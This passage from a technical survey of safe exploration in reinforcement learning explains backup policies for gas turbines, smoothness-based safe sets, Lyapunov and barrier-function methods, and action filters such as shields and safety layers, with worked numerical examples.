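The backup policy takes over when the agent reaches a state it does not know and so cannot choose a safe action. It leads the system back to a familiar area that contains only safe states. In *The Actor-Advisor* (2019), for instance, a robot drives around on a table, and near the edge a backup policy turns it until it no longer faces the drop. Many plants already have a conventional controller that can serve as the backup if it is safe, even if it is inefficient.

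If no such controller exists, the agent has to learn a backup policy from recorded data. Ordinary Q-learning would be unsuitable because it adds rewards up, so good rewards can make up for a fatal one. After the step to fuel 0.90 in the table, the turbine's rewards as the backup policy cuts the fuel are 3.14, 2.57, 1.70, 0.26 and −1.99. They add up to 5.7, although the last transition is fatal. Hans and colleagues therefore changed the Bellman equation so that it maximises the lowest single reward to come:

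Q(s, a) = min over s′ of min[ r, max Q(s′, a′) ]

The inner minimum is the smaller of the next transition's reward and the lowest reward that must be expected after it if the agent chooses well. The outer minimum is over the states s′ that could follow, so it picks the worst one. Heger's worst-case criterion concerns the worst total return rather than the lowest single reward.

The equation needs no discount factor because it contains no sum that could grow without limit. But it has an unwanted solution in which every value is minus infinity. The Siemens patent avoids this by starting all values at plus infinity, so the first round of updates replaces them with observed rewards.

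### Exploring level by level

With a safety function and a backup policy, the agent could in principle try permitted actions in any order. Hans and colleagues make it work outwards from the familiar area, so that the safety function has to extrapolate only a short way beyond the data:

1. The agent follows the backup policy until the plant settles. The states it passes through form level 0.
2. It tries every action that the safety function permits in every state of the current level. A new state reached in this way belongs to the next level.
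3. After reaching a new state, it follows the backup policy home. Any new states on the way keep the level of the state before them.
4. When the current level has no permitted actions left to try, the agent moves on to the next one.

The agent also has to reach states with untried actions. In a small deterministic system, it can map all the transitions it has seen and search the map for a route. According to the patent, this approach works for up to a few thousand states. In larger or random systems, the agent can group similar states into clusters and use reinforcement learning to find a route, with a reward of 1 for reaching a target cluster and 0 otherwise.

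### Two experiments

In the first experiment, Hans and colleagues supplied the backup policy in advance. It raised the fuel at levels up to 0.4 and lowered it at higher levels. The agent found its routes on a map. In the second experiment, the agent learned its backup policy from 324 transitions recorded by a teacher and found its routes by reinforcement learning on clusters.

Neither experiment produced a fatal transition, and both explored large parts of the state space. Two algorithms then learned policies from the collected data. The optimal policy earns an average reward of 1.166.

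| | Backup given in advance | Backup learned from a teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Exploration steps | about 52,000 | about 98,000 |
| Explored area | larger | smaller |
| Average reward, dynamic programming | 1.164 | 1.132 |
| Average reward, Neural Fitted Q-Iteration | 1.166 | 1.166 |

Neural Fitted Q-Iteration, which represents the Q-values with a neural network, found the optimal policy both times. Holding the fuel constant earns a reward of at most 1.0 per step in the long run, so the agent had to learn to vary it, gaining power at high fuel and letting the humming die down at low fuel.

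The second agent explored less because its backup policy was worse. According to the patent, the teacher had usually shown only one action in each part of the state space, and not always the best one. With no alternatives in the data, the learned policy copied that action and reduced the humming more slowly than the standard controller. Rewards therefore fell lower during recovery, and the safety function ruled out actions that would have been safe with a better backup policy.

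### What the result depended on

Hans and colleagues left the application of their method to a real plant for future work. They also left open three tasks that matter a great deal for that application: analysing the clustered version for systems with randomness, handling many state variables, and estimating the error of the safety function.

BurnSim is deterministic, so one trial of an action shows what it will always do in that state. On a real machine, a few tries can easily miss a rare failure, and the records would then show the action as safe. The definitions also share a drawback with almost-sure constraints. If random disturbances can be arbitrarily large, no state is free of risk, so every state is supercritical and no safe policy exists.

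The extrapolation could also fail. In the climb described above, a quadratic curve through the first three values in the last column predicts about −1.75 for the step to 0.90, but the true value is −10.8. The prediction is still low enough to forbid the step, but with a threshold of −2 it would have allowed it, and the turbine would have been lost. The actual safety function used more data, but it did not estimate how wrong its predictions might be. Later methods attach statistical bounds to such predictions.

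Exhaustive search is the main obstacle to using the method on larger systems. BurnSim has only two state variables and three actions, yet the first experiment took 52,000 steps. If a third variable with 20 possible values multiplied the work by 20, exploration would take about a million steps. In their survey, García and Fernández call such exploration computationally intractable when there are many states and actions. Hans and colleagues also kept the number of states down in the first experiment by rounding the humming to the nearest 0.02 after every step. This changed the simulated turbine itself, which according to the patent can't be done to a real one.

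Another problem is that the method defines damage by the reward, which in BurnSim depends on power as well as humming. A humming level of 8 is therefore fatal at fuel 0.4, where the reward is −1.87, but not at fuel 0.95, where it is 1.17. In a real combustion chamber, the same vibration is unlikely to do less damage just because the turbine is producing more power. A separate cost signal for humming would avoid this problem.

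### From BurnSim to working turbines

Siemens later used reinforcement learning in gas turbines. Siemens' *Maschinenlernen* (2017) profiles Volkmar Sterzing and Steffen Udluft, two of the inventors named on the patent. Udluft estimated that a turbine would have to run for about 100 years to produce the data that reinforcement learning usually needed at the time, so the team developed methods that learn from much less data. By 2017 their system, the Gas Turbine Autonomous Control Optimizer (GT-ACO), was running in pilot projects in the United States and South Korea.

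GT-ACO adjusts how fuel is distributed among a turbine's burners, and needs a few weeks of learning on each turbine before it can make useful changes by itself. Siemens' *Artificial Intelligence* (2017) reports a test in which an expert first set a turbine to minimise nitrogen oxide emissions. Two minutes after GT-ACO took over, emissions had fallen by a further 20 per cent. This is a company's account of a favourable test, and it does not give the number of trials. According to *Autonomous Tuning and Firing Temperature Control for Variable Engine Operating Conditions* (2018), a conference abstract, GT-ACO reduces emissions while keeping pressure fluctuations in the combustor within set limits. The task resembles BurnSim's, with emissions in place of power.

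The current product, GT Auto Tuner, runs a trained policy that continuously adjusts combustion. Siemens Energy's *GT Auto Tuner* gives a lower figure for the nitrogen oxide reduction, about 10 per cent. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* (2024) reports that Siemens Energy developed the product with the Dubai utility DEWA and that it runs on four turbines.

None of these accounts describes a safety function or exploration by levels. Siemens Energy says the product came from learning on collected data, so there is no public evidence that the 2008 method was ever used to explore a real turbine.

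Learning from recorded data avoids the danger of exploration. *Safe Policy Improvement Approaches and their Limitations* (2022) gives gas turbine control as an example of a task that often requires this approach. It examines methods that aim to produce a policy that is, with high probability, at least about as good as the controller that generated the data. The paper also shows that one class of these algorithms, Soft-SPIBB, is not provably safe, although its inventors had claimed it was, and proposes a corrected version.

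Recorded data also solve only part of the original problem, because a cautious controller never visits the settings that might be better. Researchers can avoid this limitation in simulation. *Overcoming Model Bias for Robust Offline Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) used the Industrial Benchmark, a simulated plant with many continuous variables, delayed rewards and complex noise, all of which BurnSim lacks. To collect varied data, the experimenters replaced between 0 and 100 per cent of the controller's actions with random ones. Hans and colleagues set out to avoid this kind of exploration on a real turbine. Some commercial systems do explore running turbines, though. GE's *The Smartest Path to Power* (2022) describes software that explores the space of operation, then builds a model from the data and uses it to control the turbine.

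### Backups for larger and less familiar systems

García and Fernández (2014), in *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning*, kept the backup policy but replaced the exhaustive search. They start with a safe but inefficient controller and store examples of its behaviour. Their agent adds a little random noise to the stored actions, and the controller takes over whenever the current state is too far from every stored one. The method works with continuous actions. In a business simulation with 12 state variables and 10 decisions per step, low and medium noise caused no bankruptcies over ten runs of 100 episodes. More noise earned the highest profit but caused a few bankruptcies.

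This test depends only on the agent's current state, unlike the 2008 safety function. If dangerous states lie just beyond the familiar ones, the controller takes over too late, and García and Fernández accept that some failures are then unavoidable.

Both methods need a backup policy that works wherever exploration might lead, and such a policy may not exist for a new or damaged machine. *Safe Exploration Algorithms for Reinforcement Learning Controllers* (Mannucci, Van Kampen and colleagues, 2018) presents SHERPA, an algorithm that finds temporary backups as the agent explores. It needs a rough model that gives a range for each uncertain quantity, and sensors that warn of nearby danger. Before acting, the agent looks for a short series of commands that would then bring it close to a state it has already visited. If it finds none, it does not take the action. SHERPA avoided dangerous states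 in a simplified quadrotor simulation. For more complex dynamics, a second algorithm, OptiSHERPA, ranks the available commands by a measure of safety.

Mannucci, van Kampen and colleagues (2016) compared two safety measures in *A novel approach with safety metrics for real-time exploration of uncertain environments*. One scores predicted states by whether the agent has visited them or its sensors have marked them as safe, and the other by how close they are to visited states. In a simulated room, a quadrotor had to fly for 300 steps without hitting a wall. With random actions, it lasted 19 steps on average. With the first measure, it succeeded in every run, and with the second, in 44 per cent of runs.

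The researchers then applied both measures to an aircraft that had to stay within 80 feet of its starting altitude without stalling, for 600 steps of a tenth of a second. The agent succeeded in only 15.7 per cent of runs with the first measure and 22 per cent with the second. The elevator affects altitude only indirectly, through the aircraft's pitch and angle of attack, so a descent takes time to correct. But the agent predicted at most half a second ahead, because its model was too uncertain for longer predictions to be useful. In a typical failure, it let the aircraft sink while every prediction still looked safe. Near the limit, none of the commands it considered was safe, so it chose actions at random.

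## How can an agent tell that an untried action is safe?

In Mannucci and colleagues' aircraft test, the agent got into danger because it could not predict far enough ahead. An agent without a good model or a reliable backup policy needs other evidence about untried actions. It can learn warning signs from experience, or its designers can derive a guarantee from an assumption about the world, such as that neighbouring states are about equally safe.

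### Warning signs learned from experience

Gehring and Precup (2013), in *Smart Exploration in Reinforcement Learning using Absolute Temporal Difference Errors*, steer the agent towards states where the effects of its actions are easy to predict, which they call controllable. For each state and action, the agent keeps a running average of the size of the temporal-difference error δ, ignoring its sign. The controllability C is the negative of this average:

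C(s, a) ← C(s, a) − α′ ( |δ| + C(s, a) )

The agent then prefers the action with the highest Q(s, a) + ωC(s, a), where ω sets how much predictability counts.

One test of controllability used a grid of 18 by 18 squares with slippery patches. Leaving an ordinary square earned −1, and leaving a slippery one earned a random amount between −12 and 10. Both average −1, so an agent that maximizes expected return has no reason to avoid the patches. But once the Q-values are right, the average size of the error is about 5.5 on slippery squares and close to 0 elsewhere. Agents that used controllability learned faster than plain Sarsa, and their returns varied less. In a simulated helicopter task, they also flew for longer while learning. Gehring and Precup warn, however, that a preference for predictable states can keep the agent from the best policy.

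None of this helps before the agent has had an accident. If all estimates start at 0, a move over a cliff looks as controllable as any other until the agent falls. The first fall produces a large error and C drops. But if the fall always has the same result, the Q-value soon predicts it, the errors shrink, and C climbs back towards 0, because controllability measures how surprising a result is. By then, the low Q-value learned from these falls keeps the agent away from the cliff.

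Law (2005), in *Risk-Directed Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, measures risk by entropy and expected immediate reward. The entropy of an action describes how unpredictable the next state is. It is 1 bit if two next states are equally likely, about 0.47 bits if the odds are nine to one, and 0 if the result is certain. The reward term is needed because a certain fall has zero entropy. The agent combines the risk U with the Q-value,

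p (1 − U(s, a)) + (1 − p) Q(s, a)

and takes actions with a higher score more often. In Law's experiments, which used small worlds with cliffs, this could give better performance during learning than softmax exploration. However, calculating the entropy requires the transition probabilities. An agent that has to learn these from experience cannot know the entropy of an action it has never taken.

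### Keeping a way back

Moldovan and Abbeel's 2012 rule protects an agent from the start if the agent begins with reasonable beliefs. The agent assigns probabilities to the different ways the world might work, and may explore only where its probability of getting back to its starting point is at least a set value. This probability accounts for both the agent's uncertainty about the world and bad luck.

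Suppose a rover must keep its chance of returning at 0.95 or more, and it believes it can climb back up each of two slopes with probability 0.97. It may go down either slope alone, but if the risks are independent, it may not plan a trip down both, because its chance of returning would be 0.97 × 0.97, or about 0.94. Finding the best exploration policy under this rule is NP-hard, so Moldovan and Abbeel used a stricter rule that let them find a policy by linear programming.

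The guarantee depends on the initial beliefs. If the rover's designers assumed firm ground when they arrived at the figure of 0.97, but the slope is loose sand, the rover may get stuck on its first trip even though it follows the rule exactly.

Ray and colleagues' objection that some irreversible actions are good still applies. On the last day of its mission, a rover might learn most by driving into a crater that it cannot leave, but the returnability rule would forbid this. The rule can also allow harmful actions, because a rover that crushes a valuable instrument may still be able to drive home. Returnability therefore works best when the main danger is getting stuck.

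In 2017, Benjamin Eysenbach and colleagues proposed training two policies, one to do the task and a reset policy to return the agent to the start. The reset policy's Q-values estimate how well it could return after a proposed action. If the estimate is too low, the agent abandons the attempt and the reset policy takes over. If the reset policy fails, a person has to put the robot back. In simulated tasks, this method greatly reduced the number of manual resets. But the reset policy's Q-values have the same weakness as controllability, because they are mostly wrong early in training and the agent improves them partly through failed returns.

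### Safety that varies smoothly

An agent can tell that a place it has never visited is safe if it knows how fast safety can change with distance. Suppose a location is safe when its safety value is at least 0.5, and the value changes by at most 0.5 per metre. If the agent is sure that the value at its current location is at least 0.9, every location within (0.9 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.8 metres must also be safe. The agent can move to one of these locations, take another measurement and identify more safe locations from there. Where the values approach 0.5, this distance shrinks towards zero and the expansion stops.

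The guarantee depends on the limit on the rate of change, called a Lipschitz constant. If the constant is set too low and safety can actually change by 1 per metre, a location 0.8 metres away may have a value of only 0.1, but the agent would classify it as safe and drive there. Setting the constant too high makes the agent too cautious. At 2 per metre, the agent can use the same measurement to certify only locations within 0.2 metres, so if the possible locations are half a metre apart, it never leaves its starting point.

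Measurements are also noisy, and many methods handle this with a Gaussian process, a statistical method that infers a whole function from a limited number of measurements. For every state it gives an estimate μ and a standard deviation σ, which is small near the measurements and larger far from them. The agent treats a state as safe if

μ − βσ ≥ h

where h is the required safety value and β sets the degree of caution. With h = 0.5 and β = 2, an estimate of 0.8 is good enough if σ is 0.1, but not if it is 0.2. The smoothness assumption is now in the kernel, a formula that sets how much a measurement at one point reveals about another. If the kernel makes the function too smooth, σ is too small and the agent is overconfident.

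Early methods of this kind, such as SafeOpt (2015), could switch directly to any setting they had certified as safe in order to test it, but a robot may have to pass through other states to reach a new one. In 2016, Matteo Turchetta, Felix Berkenkamp and Andreas Krause extended the approach to Markov decision processes by adding two conditions. The agent must be able to reach a new state through states already known to be safe, and it must be able to return through safe states. For example, a flat ledge below a drop may be safe to stand on, but the rover must not go there if it cannot climb out.

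In 2020, Akifumi Wachi and Yanan Sui added a way to pursue reward. Their algorithm, SNO-MDP, first expands the safe set and then looks for the best policy inside it. It can stop expanding the set early if the best policy no longer leads towards uncertified states.

The computing time for a Gaussian process grows with the cube of the number of measurements, so twice as much data takes eight times as long. *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (Murali, Deka and Baumann, 2026) replaces the Gaussian process with a weighted average of nearby measurements. The map has a fixed number of squares, so the agent can keep running totals for each square and update only those close to the latest measurement. Each update then takes the same time however much data there is.

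Their error bound has two parts: error from noise, which shrinks with more data, and error from averaging over a neighbourhood where safety varies, which does not. With the settings for their artificial map of 400 squares, the bound is about 0.33 after one measurement nearby, 0.14 after ten and 0.10 after 100, and it cannot fall below 0.08. The agent therefore cannot certify ground that is only just safe, however often it measures.

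The agent stays safe throughout training with a probability of at least 95 per cent if the assumptions hold. These include a known Lipschitz constant and a starting area known to be safe. The agent must also know exactly where each action leads, so only the reward and the safety values can be unknown. A rover whose wheels slip does not meet this requirement, because it could land on a square it did not mean to enter.

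Murali and colleagues compared their algorithm, CoLSAFE-MDP, with SNO-MDP on a 40 by 40 map of real Martian terrain. Slopes steeper than 29 degrees counted as unsafe, and these made up about a sixth of the map. CoLSAFE-MDP finished exploring in 0.79 seconds of computing time without a violation. SNO-MDP took 10.73 seconds and entered an unsafe square once. That violation does not contradict the theory behind SNO-MDP, because the researchers set its confidence parameter by hand. They also reused the Lipschitz constant from the artificial map, so their theorem covers the Martian result only if the terrain is at least as smooth as that constant implies. Murali and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm expands the safe set more cautiously and needs more steps. On a real rover, the extra driving could easily take longer than the ten seconds of computing it saves.

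### Staying where recovery is certain

The methods for maps assume that the agent knows how it moves. When the dynamics are unknown, the agent must determine whether it could still bring the system under control after an experiment. Control engineers do this with a Lyapunov function, which gives every state a number, like the height of a ball in a bowl, that is zero at the target state and positive elsewhere. If a policy lowers this number at every step from any state where it is below some threshold, the system stays below that threshold and settles at the target. The states from which it settles form the policy's region of attraction.

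Suppose a machine has to stay upright. Without the motor, its deviation x from upright grows by 20 per cent per step, and the motor can reduce the deviation by at most 1 per step. At full power, the next deviation is 1.2x − 1, which is smaller than x only if x is below 5. With x² as the Lyapunov function, the region of attraction is all deviations smaller than 5 in either direction. The machine will fall over from a deviation of 6 whatever the motor does.

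An agent that knows only that the growth rate is between 15 and 25 per cent has to plan for 25 per cent. The condition becomes 1.25x − 1 < x, so it can be sure of recovery only when x is below 4. It can try new actions there, as long as they cannot take x to 4 or above at any plausible growth rate. If the data narrow the growth rate to between 19 and 21 per cent, the certified limit rises to about 4.76.

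Berkenkamp, Turchetta and colleagues built a model-based method on this principle in 2017. Their agent starts with a policy that is safe in a small region and learns the dynamics with a Gaussian process. It checks that the Lyapunov function decreases under every plausible model, and collects data where the model's predictions are most uncertain. It then improves the policy and enlarges the safe region. In simulation, the agent learned to balance a pendulum without letting it fall.

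If the true growth rate in the example were 30 per cent, outside the range the agent considers plausible, the agent could recover only from deviations below 3.33. An agent that trusted its limit of 4.76 might let the deviation reach 4. Even at full power, the deviation would then grow to 4.2 and then 4.46, and the machine would fall.

The designer must also supply a suitable Lyapunov function. Gehring and Precup point out that one does not always exist and may be difficult to find. Checking the condition is also difficult, because the method tests it on a grid of states and relies on smoothness between the grid points. A grid with 100 points per variable has 10,000 points for a pendulum's angle and speed, but 10²⁴ for the 12 state variables of the helicopter task.

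### Testing a policy on many plausible models

*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* avoids the grid by drawing a finite number of models that fit what the agent knows. Before each episode, the agent looks for a policy whose expected cost stays under the limit in every one of them. Suppose the limit is 12 and a policy has expected costs of 8, 11 and 14 under three models. An agent that checked only the average, 11, would accept the policy, but this agent rejects it because the third cost is over the limit. As data accumulate, the models become more alike and the agent can accept more policies.

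The algorithm, SBSRL, also treats exploration as a constraint, requiring the policy to pass through situations where the model's total uncertainty exceeds a threshold. If the most rewarding safe policy already does so, the agent follows it. When no safe policy can meet this constraint, there is little left to learn, and exploration ends.

The safety theorem requires at least one sampled model to be close to the truth, and it lowers the cost limit to allow for the remaining difference. If the model's predictions are off by at most ζ in each state variable, the limit has to fall by

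ζ √n T² c / σ

where n is the number of state variables, T the number of steps, c the highest cost per step and σ the size of the random noise. With two variables, 100 steps, c = 1 and σ = 0.1, keeping this reduction down to 1 requires a model that is accurate to about seven millionths. Finding one by random sampling could take an enormous number of samples. The paper acknowledges that its bound on the number can be large and reports that far fewer were enough in practice. The experiments with Gaussian processes used 30.

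The theorem also assumes that the true dynamics differ from a prior model by no more than a known amount, and that some policy is safe under every model within that range. If the true dynamics fall outside that range, a policy can pass the check on every sample and still be unsafe. Even when all the assumptions hold, the guarantee covers only the expected cost of each episode.

On two simulated tasks, swinging up a pendulum and a pole on a cart, SBSRL stayed within its safety limits throughout training in all five runs. A version that checked only the average model exceeded them on both tasks. The main runs used a sampling method that needs less computation but that the theorem does not cover. The method that the theorem covers also had no violations.

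For larger problems, SBSRL replaces the Gaussian process with five neural networks, and the theorems no longer apply. The researchers tested this version on a remote-controlled race car that had to steer around tyres to a goal, making 60 control decisions per second. They trained it on 25,000 recorded transitions from a safe but mediocre policy, then let it learn for 75 episodes, and repeated this three times. The cost was the kinetic energy lost in collisions, with a limit that allowed light contact. The car improved on the original policy and kept its average cost within the limit, while the version that used only the average estimate had higher costs. The result is encouraging, but it depended on starting with a policy that could already drive the car safely.

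### Working out the safe set from data

Hashimoto, Kimura and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs*, shrink a set of states instead of growing a safe one. They start with all the states that the designer allows. For each state, they calculate backwards from the last step the highest probability of remaining in the set for N steps, and they remove the state if this probability is below 1 − ε. Other states may fail the test once the set is smaller, so they repeat the calculation until no more states drop out.

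The result also shows which actions are safe in each state, so it can be used to filter actions. Its guarantee covers N steps at a time. If ε is 0.05, the guaranteed probability of staying safe is 95 per cent for one period of N steps, but only about 60 per cent for ten periods in a row.

The agent does not know the transition probabilities, so it estimates them from data and uses cautious lower bounds. This method requires the probabilities to be a weighted sum of known features of the state and action. Hashimoto and colleagues adopt this assumption as a workable compromise and do not claim that real machines satisfy it. If it fails, the lower bounds may be too high, and the set may include states from which the agent cannot stay safe. The certificate also requires data that was not used to find the set, because a set chosen for looking safe in one batch will tend to pass a test on the same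 batch.

They tested the method on a version of MountainCar, in which an underpowered car has to rock back and forth in a valley to get up a hill. Each learning algorithm ran 30 times with the filter and 30 times without it:

| | Runs with no unsafe step | Runs that reached the goal |
|---|---|---|
| DQN without the filter | 9 | 23 |
| DQN with the filter | 30 | 28 |
| Sarsa without the filter | 9 | 23 |
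| Sarsa with the filter | 30 | 20 |

DQN is a form of Q-learning that uses a neural network. The filter may have hindered Sarsa because the car needs a lot of momentum to reach the goal, and the filter restricts its actions near the edge of the safe set. The task has only two state variables and three actions. The method divides the states into a grid, so, like the Lyapunov check, it scales poorly as the number of variables grows.

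### Learning without unsafe samples

Alternatively, an agent can avoid any action whose safety is in doubt. *Safe-Support Q-Learning* (Lim, Jeong and Lee, 2026) collects all its training data with a policy that stays within a safe set. This behaviour policy must vary its actions enough for the agent to find improvements, but it need not be good at the task.

The difficulty is that the agent never sees what unsafe actions lead to. A neural network may assign them high Q-values by mistake, and ordinary Q-learning would spread these errors because it always uses the highest value in the next state. Lim and colleagues replace that maximum with

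λ ln Σ π_b(a′ | s′) exp( Q(s′, a′) / λ )

where π_b is the behaviour policy, slightly smoothed so that every action has some probability. Suppose the behaviour policy gives one action a probability of 99 per cent and its Q-value is 5. Smoothing gives an untried action the remaining 1 per cent, and the network wrongly values it at 10. Ordinary Q-learning would use 10. With λ = 5, the formula gives about 5.1, so the error has little effect.

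This discourages untried actions but does not exclude them. The final policy chooses each action with probability proportional to π_b exp(Q/λ). In the example, it takes the untried action about 3 per cent of the time with λ = 5, but 60 per cent with λ = 1. The promise of no unsafe samples therefore applies only to data collection, and only if the behaviour policy stays in the safe set. Lim and colleagues assume that it does, but acknowledge that this can be hard to ensure.

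The tests used five runs per setting on FrozenLake, a 16-square grid with holes, and on CartPole, where a cart balances a pole. On FrozenLake, the agent outperformed the behaviour policy and learned faster and more steadily than ordinary Q-learning from the same policy. On CartPole with a choice of two pushes, it reached the best possible performance, and its pole generally leaned less than those of other methods with similar returns. When the pushes could vary continuously and the agent had to infer the behaviour policy from recorded data, it stayed too close to an inaccurate copy of that policy and earned low returns.

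## Can a separate check block dangerous actions?

Hashimoto and colleagues' filter kept the MountainCar agents out of unsafe states without changing their learning algorithms. Many other methods share this design. At each step the learner proposes an action, an action filter checks it, and the system carries out either that action or a safer one. Safety then depends on the filter, so the learner can be a large neural network whose decisions nobody can predict. But the filter needs information about which actions are dangerous, and the main kinds of filter differ in where that information comes from.

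### Shields built from rules and a coarse model

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues compute their filter, which they call a shield, before training starts. The designer writes the safety requirement in temporal logic, a formal language for rules about the order of events, such as "whenever a valve opens, it stays open for at least three seconds". The designer also supplies an abstraction, a coarse model with finitely many states that allows for everything the real system might do.

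Their example is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. Up to 1 litre per second flows out, and between 1 and 2 litres per second flow in while the valve is open. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds to limit wear. The agent has to learn to save energy within these rules.

The algorithm treats the problem as a game in which the controller sets the valve and an opponent chooses the flows. Like Hashimoto and colleagues' method, it shrinks the set of permitted states, here by removing every state from which the opponent can force a violation. The shield then allows only actions that are certain to lead to one of the remaining states.

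Simple arithmetic gives the same result for the tank. The model treats any level above 99 litres as too full. Once the valve opens, the level can rise by 6 litres before the valve may close again, so the shield forbids opening it above 93 litres. Once the valve closes, the level can fall by 3 litres before the valve may open again, so the shield keeps it open until the level reaches 4 litres. A filter that checked only one second ahead would let the agent open the valve at 97 litres, and the tank could then overflow before the valve was allowed to close.

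The shield blocks an action only if, according to the abstraction, the action could lead to a violation that the controller could not prevent later. The shield can also be much simpler than the task. In the Atari game Seaquest, the agent learned from screen images, but the shield needed only the submarine's depth, its oxygen and the number of divers on board. The shield stopped the agent from breaking two rules about surfacing and did not change its performance. In a driving task, the shielded car learned faster and never hit a wall, while the unshielded car was still crashing at the end of training.

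The guarantee fails if the abstraction is wrong. If a faulty valve let in 3 litres per second, opening it at 93 litres could take the tank to 102. The computation needed to build the shield also grows exponentially with the number of states, so Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, consider the method practical only for small sets of discrete states.

### Safety layers that make the smallest correction

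A shield can check a short list of actions one by one, but a motor force or a valve position can take infinitely many values. For such actions, Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, add a safety layer to the policy, which changes an unsafe action as little as possible. The layer predicts a safety signal c, such as a temperature, one step ahead:

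c(s′) ≈ c(s) + g(s)·a

Here g(s) lists how strongly each part of the action affects the signal. A small neural network learns these sensitivities from recorded data. If the signal must stay at or below d, the closest action that meets the limit is

a* = a − λg, where λ = max(0, (c(s) + g·a − d) / (g·g))

Suppose a server room is at 24 °C, the limit is 25 °C, and two controls have sensitivities of 2 and 1. The agent proposes settings of 1 and 0.5, which would bring the temperature to 26.5 °C. The excess is 1.5 and g·g is 5, so λ is 0.3. The layer changes the settings to 0.4 and 0.2, which gives exactly 25 °C. It changes the first control more because that one has the larger effect.

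The formula assumes that at most one limit matters at a time. In a tight corner, a correction that moves a robot away from one wall could push it into another. Dalal and colleagues suggest treating the distance to the nearer of two walls as a single signal, which worked in a preliminary test.

The researchers tested the safety layer on four simulated tasks, two with a ball whose velocity the agent sets and two with a spaceship that it steers by thrust. They ran an evaluation episode after each training episode, and with the safety layer these had no violations in any of the ten runs per task. Penalising the agent for going near the walls left many violations at all six penalty-zone distances they tried. In the spaceship tasks, only the agent with the safety layer learned to reach the target, because the other agents kept hitting walls, which ended the episode.

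This record does not include the data used to train the safety layer. For each task, the researchers first ran 1,000 episodes of random actions, ending an episode early if the agent crossed a boundary. On a real plant, they expect a conservative controller to take over at that point, with the limit set low enough to leave a margin. When they instead collected data by repeating one random action throughout each episode, the model predicted more accurately but the safety layer performed worse.

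Because the layer checks only one step ahead, it may also react too late if the machine is heavy or fast. Dalal and colleagues therefore made it start correcting the spaceship 0.05 units from the walls of a corridor 1 unit wide. A faster ship needs a wider margin, because with constant braking, doubling its speed quadruples the distance it needs to stop.

### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function makes the filter stricter as danger gets closer. The designer chooses a function h of the state that is positive in the safe region, zero on its boundary and negative outside it. As Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, explain, the filter then allows only actions that satisfy

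dh/dt ≥ −α(h)

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. Let h be a robot's distance from a wall and let α(h) be 0.5h, with 0.5 as a rate per second. At 4 metres from the wall, the robot may approach at no more than 2 metres per second, and at 1 metre, at no more than 0.5. If the learner proposes 3 metres per second at a distance of 4 metres, the filter reduces this to 2, but it leaves a proposal of 1.5 unchanged. A robot that always moves at the maximum speed is 4e^(−0.5t) metres from the wall after t seconds, so it never reaches it.

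Some earlier methods required h never to decrease, which would have stopped the robot from approaching the wall at all. The newer condition also makes the robot return if something pushes it past the boundary. At 0.2 metres past, h is −0.2 and the robot must move back at 0.1 metres per second or faster.

Like a safety layer, the filter makes the smallest change to the proposed action that satisfies the condition. For a large class of machines, finding that change is a quadratic program, which a computer can solve quickly. But the filter differs from a safety layer in using a known model of the dynamics, so Ames and colleagues can prove that the system stays safe.

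The proof requires every state to have an action that satisfies the condition. This is easy if the robot can change its speed instantly. If it can't, then with a rate of 0.5 per second, a robot moving at the speed limit 4 metres from the wall has to brake at 1 metre per second squared to stay within the limit. With a rate of 2 per second, the limit at 4 metres would be 8 metres per second, and the robot would have to brake at 16 metres per second squared. If it can brake at only 3 metres per second squared, it needs about 11 metres to stop and will hit the wall. The designer must then choose an h that depends on speed as well as distance.

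Finding a suitable h is often the hardest part. Krasowski and colleagues note that the effort can grow exponentially with the number of state variables, and that moving obstacles make it harder still. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) describes an implementation on an F-16 jet, so the method is not limited to small robots.

### Reachability and plans for escape

A reachability filter calculates every state the system could reach after an action, allowing for all the disturbances in its model. It allows the action only if all these states are safe and each leaves at least one safe next action. In one version that Krasowski and colleagues describe, the learner acts freely inside the safe set, and a controller steers the system back when it reaches the edge. This version can handle safe sets of any shape but becomes impractical with more than about four state variables. Representing the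 sets by simpler shapes makes larger problems manageable, but the shapes must enclose every reachable state, so the filter may block some safe actions.

A predictive filter checks each action without computing the whole safe set. Before each step, it searches for a plan that starts with the proposed action, or one close to it, and leads into a small region where a known controller can keep the system safe indefinitely. If it finds no plan, the system continues with the last one that passed. For example, a car could accelerate as long as full braking afterwards would still stop it before the next obstacle. If a later check fails, the car brakes as already planned. The safety function of Hans and colleagues also checked whether the system could return to safety, but it estimated this from earlier recoveries, while the predictive filter calculates it from a model.

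Another approach redefines the actions so that none of them needs correcting. *Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Constraint Manifold* (Liu, Bou-Ammar and colleagues, 2024) writes each constraint as k(s) ≤ 0 and adds a variable μ ≥ 0 that measures the remaining room, so that k(s) + μ = 0. The agent then chooses only among movements that keep this equation true, so the robot meets the constraint even if the agent chooses at random. The method needs the robot's dynamics and a smooth formula for each constraint. If disturbances are bounded, it limits the size of violations but does not rule them out.

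### Recovery policies learned from accidents

For a robot that works from camera images, nobody may be able to write down a model or a barrier function. Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020), in *Recovery RL*, learn the filter from recorded violations instead. They train an estimate of future risk,

Q_risk(s, a) = c + (1 − c) γ_risk E[Q_risk(s′, a′)]

where c is 1 if the current state is a violation and 0 otherwise. If the estimate for a proposed action exceeds a threshold, a recovery policy takes over. This policy is also learned, by training it to reduce the risk estimate, so it differs from a backup policy that engineers already trust.

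The discount γ_risk determines how early the warning comes. With a discount of 0.8, a collision that is certain to happen has a risk of 0.17 when it is eight steps away and 0.21 when it is seven steps away. If the threshold is 0.2, recovery starts seven steps before the collision, which is too late for a robot that needs ten steps to stop.

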